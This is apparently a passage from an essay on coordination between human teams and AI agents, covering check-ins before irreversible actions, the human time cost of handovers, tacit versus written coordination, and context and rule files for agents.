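Lindley and colleagues suggest that systems should prompt people to rebuild before any action that would be hard to undo and depends on a document whose status is uncertain. For the March launch, the prompt would come just before the agent pays for the advertisements. The researchers have not tested this framework. They developed it partly from this team and two others, including their own, so the cases illustrate the cycle but can't show that such prompts would improve a team's work.

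Coactive design, an approach that Matthew Johnson and colleagues set out in 2014, clarifies what a useful check-in needs. Designers start with how partners depend on each other and try to make each one observable, predictable and directable, so that the other can see what it is doing, anticipate what it will do next, and change its course.

A context file mainly makes an agent easier to direct. It doesn't show people how the agent has interpreted an instruction. If the agent writes "I'm assuming a March launch" before it spends anything, people can correct the assumption if it's wrong. Learning to predict the agent takes longer, because people have to watch it work, which is easier when it acts at a human pace. As they learn what to expect, they can drop some of the check-ins and gradually give the agent more autonomy.

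### The price of forty handovers

Check-ins and messages take time. Suppose a project has 40 handovers, and each needs a message that takes two minutes to write and one to read. That adds up to two hours. A practised team might need messages for only ten of the handovers, because the next person usually knows what to do, so it would spend 30 minutes.

An AI can read or write such a message in seconds, so the human time depends on who is at each end.

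| Handover | Human time for 40 handovers |
|---|---|
| Person to person | 120 minutes |
| Person to AI | 80 minutes |
| AI to person | 40 minutes |
| AI to AI | Almost none |

The third row holds only if the AI keeps its messages short. An agent can write a page as easily as a line, and if each message takes four minutes to read, 40 of them take 160 minutes. If each takes more than three minutes, the team spends more human time than it did when people both wrote and read the messages. The human time in the last row stays low only until somebody has to check what the agents did.

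Long messages can also leave out what the reader needs. In a scientific team that Lindley and colleagues studied, handovers of AI-generated code and analyses often conveyed what the work was but not why someone had done it that way. Finding out the reason could easily take longer than reading the message, though the researchers did not time these handovers.

The AI's speed helps most when people write something once and agents use it many times. If a rule takes ten minutes to write and replaces a two-minute message at each later handover to an agent, it makes up for the writing time after five handovers, not counting the time needed to keep it up to date.

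Explicit coordination also takes people's attention. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites research in which developers dismissed 62% of the AI interventions that came in the middle of a task and were most receptive at natural breaks. It also cites evidence that staying involved can be worth the effort. Developers who worked with an agent in small steps resolved 83% of issues, compared with 38% for those who handed over the whole job. If developers chose their own approach, some of that gap may come from differences in their skill or in the issues they tackled.

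Saying less can also waste time. The practised team saves 90 minutes by leaving out 30 messages, but it would lose two hours if it guessed wrong twice and each mistake took an hour to fix.

### Why leave so much unsaid in the first place?

One can argue that tacit coordination was never an ideal worth preserving, because it works well only for insiders. Without Jonas to ask, Noor might still be guessing whom to copy. In *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a survey about the AI tools developers want, one respondent said new engineers have to piece things together from outdated documents. Of the 157 people who answered on documentation and collaboration, 30.6% wanted AI to help newcomers get started. They did not want it to replace mentors, though, and one wrote that newcomers need other people to feel welcome.

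Leaving things unsaid can also hide disagreement. When an agent asked the scientific team a question about its analysis, three members gave three different answers. Until then, each could reasonably have taken the others' silence for agreement.

Groups can fail to use what their members know even when they talk. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of students choose between candidates for student president. In some groups, each member knew different good things about the best candidate, so the group had to pool its information to recognise that candidate. These groups usually chose someone else, and their discussions favoured what several members already knew.

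Probability explains part of this. Suppose each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one of them knows has a 30% chance of coming up. A fact that all four know comes up unless all four leave it out, so its chance is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. According to Chen and colleagues, the problem gets worse because people withhold ideas that others might judge, and groups settle on an answer before exploring the alternatives.

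A written list of what each person knows would help with all of this, and an AI could collect it from each person separately, before anyone has heard the others' opinions. The AI would still have to avoid giving a fact extra weight just because four people wrote it down.

But the students in that experiment were discussing a decision, so their failure is evidence against assuming that colleagues already know what you know, not against a scrub nurse silently offering the next instrument. A team could put its facts, reasons and disagreements in writing and still leave routine timing unspoken.

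### Writing for an AI, and what people get out of it

Spelling things out for an AI sometimes helps the people on the team too. The scientific team used "question loops", in which an agent asked one structured question at a time before it started an analysis. Language models seldom ask enough clarifying questions on their own, so the team made these questions part of its routine. Members often gathered around one screen, debated each question and agreed on an answer. The answers went into a specification that both people and agents could read. Members reported leaving with a common language and a clearer idea of where the work stood.

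These benefits came from the discussion as much as from the document. Much of what persuaded the group, including objections and side decisions, was never written into the specification. Absent colleagues and agents that read the file later saw the conclusion but not the argument for it. If one member had answered the agent's questions alone, the file might have looked the same, but the other two answers would never have come up.

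*ZORO* (2026) describes a tool that helps developers make coding agents follow rules. Its users spent less effort repeatedly checking code and more on checking the rules themselves. According to the paper, this work on the rules is worthwhile because people who have good rules don't need to supervise the agent so closely later.

But a team can spend a lot of time revising the rules it gives an AI. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a survey of 99 practitioners in which 78% of developers said they had changed rules to correct AI errors, most often by adding prohibitions. Agents' work can also give people more to check. In the scientific team, one AI-generated analysis might need approval from several specialists, but it was rarely clear who had to check which part. Lindley and colleagues' own shared workspace held 186 meeting transcripts, and they found it hard to tell what their agents were drawing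 on.

People may not get much use from documents written for agents. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found that short, task-oriented pages helped agents, while reference documentation written for people could lead agents to use overcomplicated strategies. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao, 2026), instruction files for agents and agents' own working notes accounted for 60.5% of the times agents read or wrote documentation, and traditional technical documents for 10.6%. If a team keeps its agents' files current and neglects the rest, the next person to join will still have to learn from outdated pages.

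Ghimire and Damian note that one person often writes the context file, sometimes with an agent's help, so it may record that person's view of the project rather than the team's. If Rosa writes on her own that nobody may touch the payment code, an agent can follow the rule without anyone finding out that Sam disagrees. At a meeting, Sam could object, and Rosa might settle for a comment beside the pause, where he and the agent would both see it.
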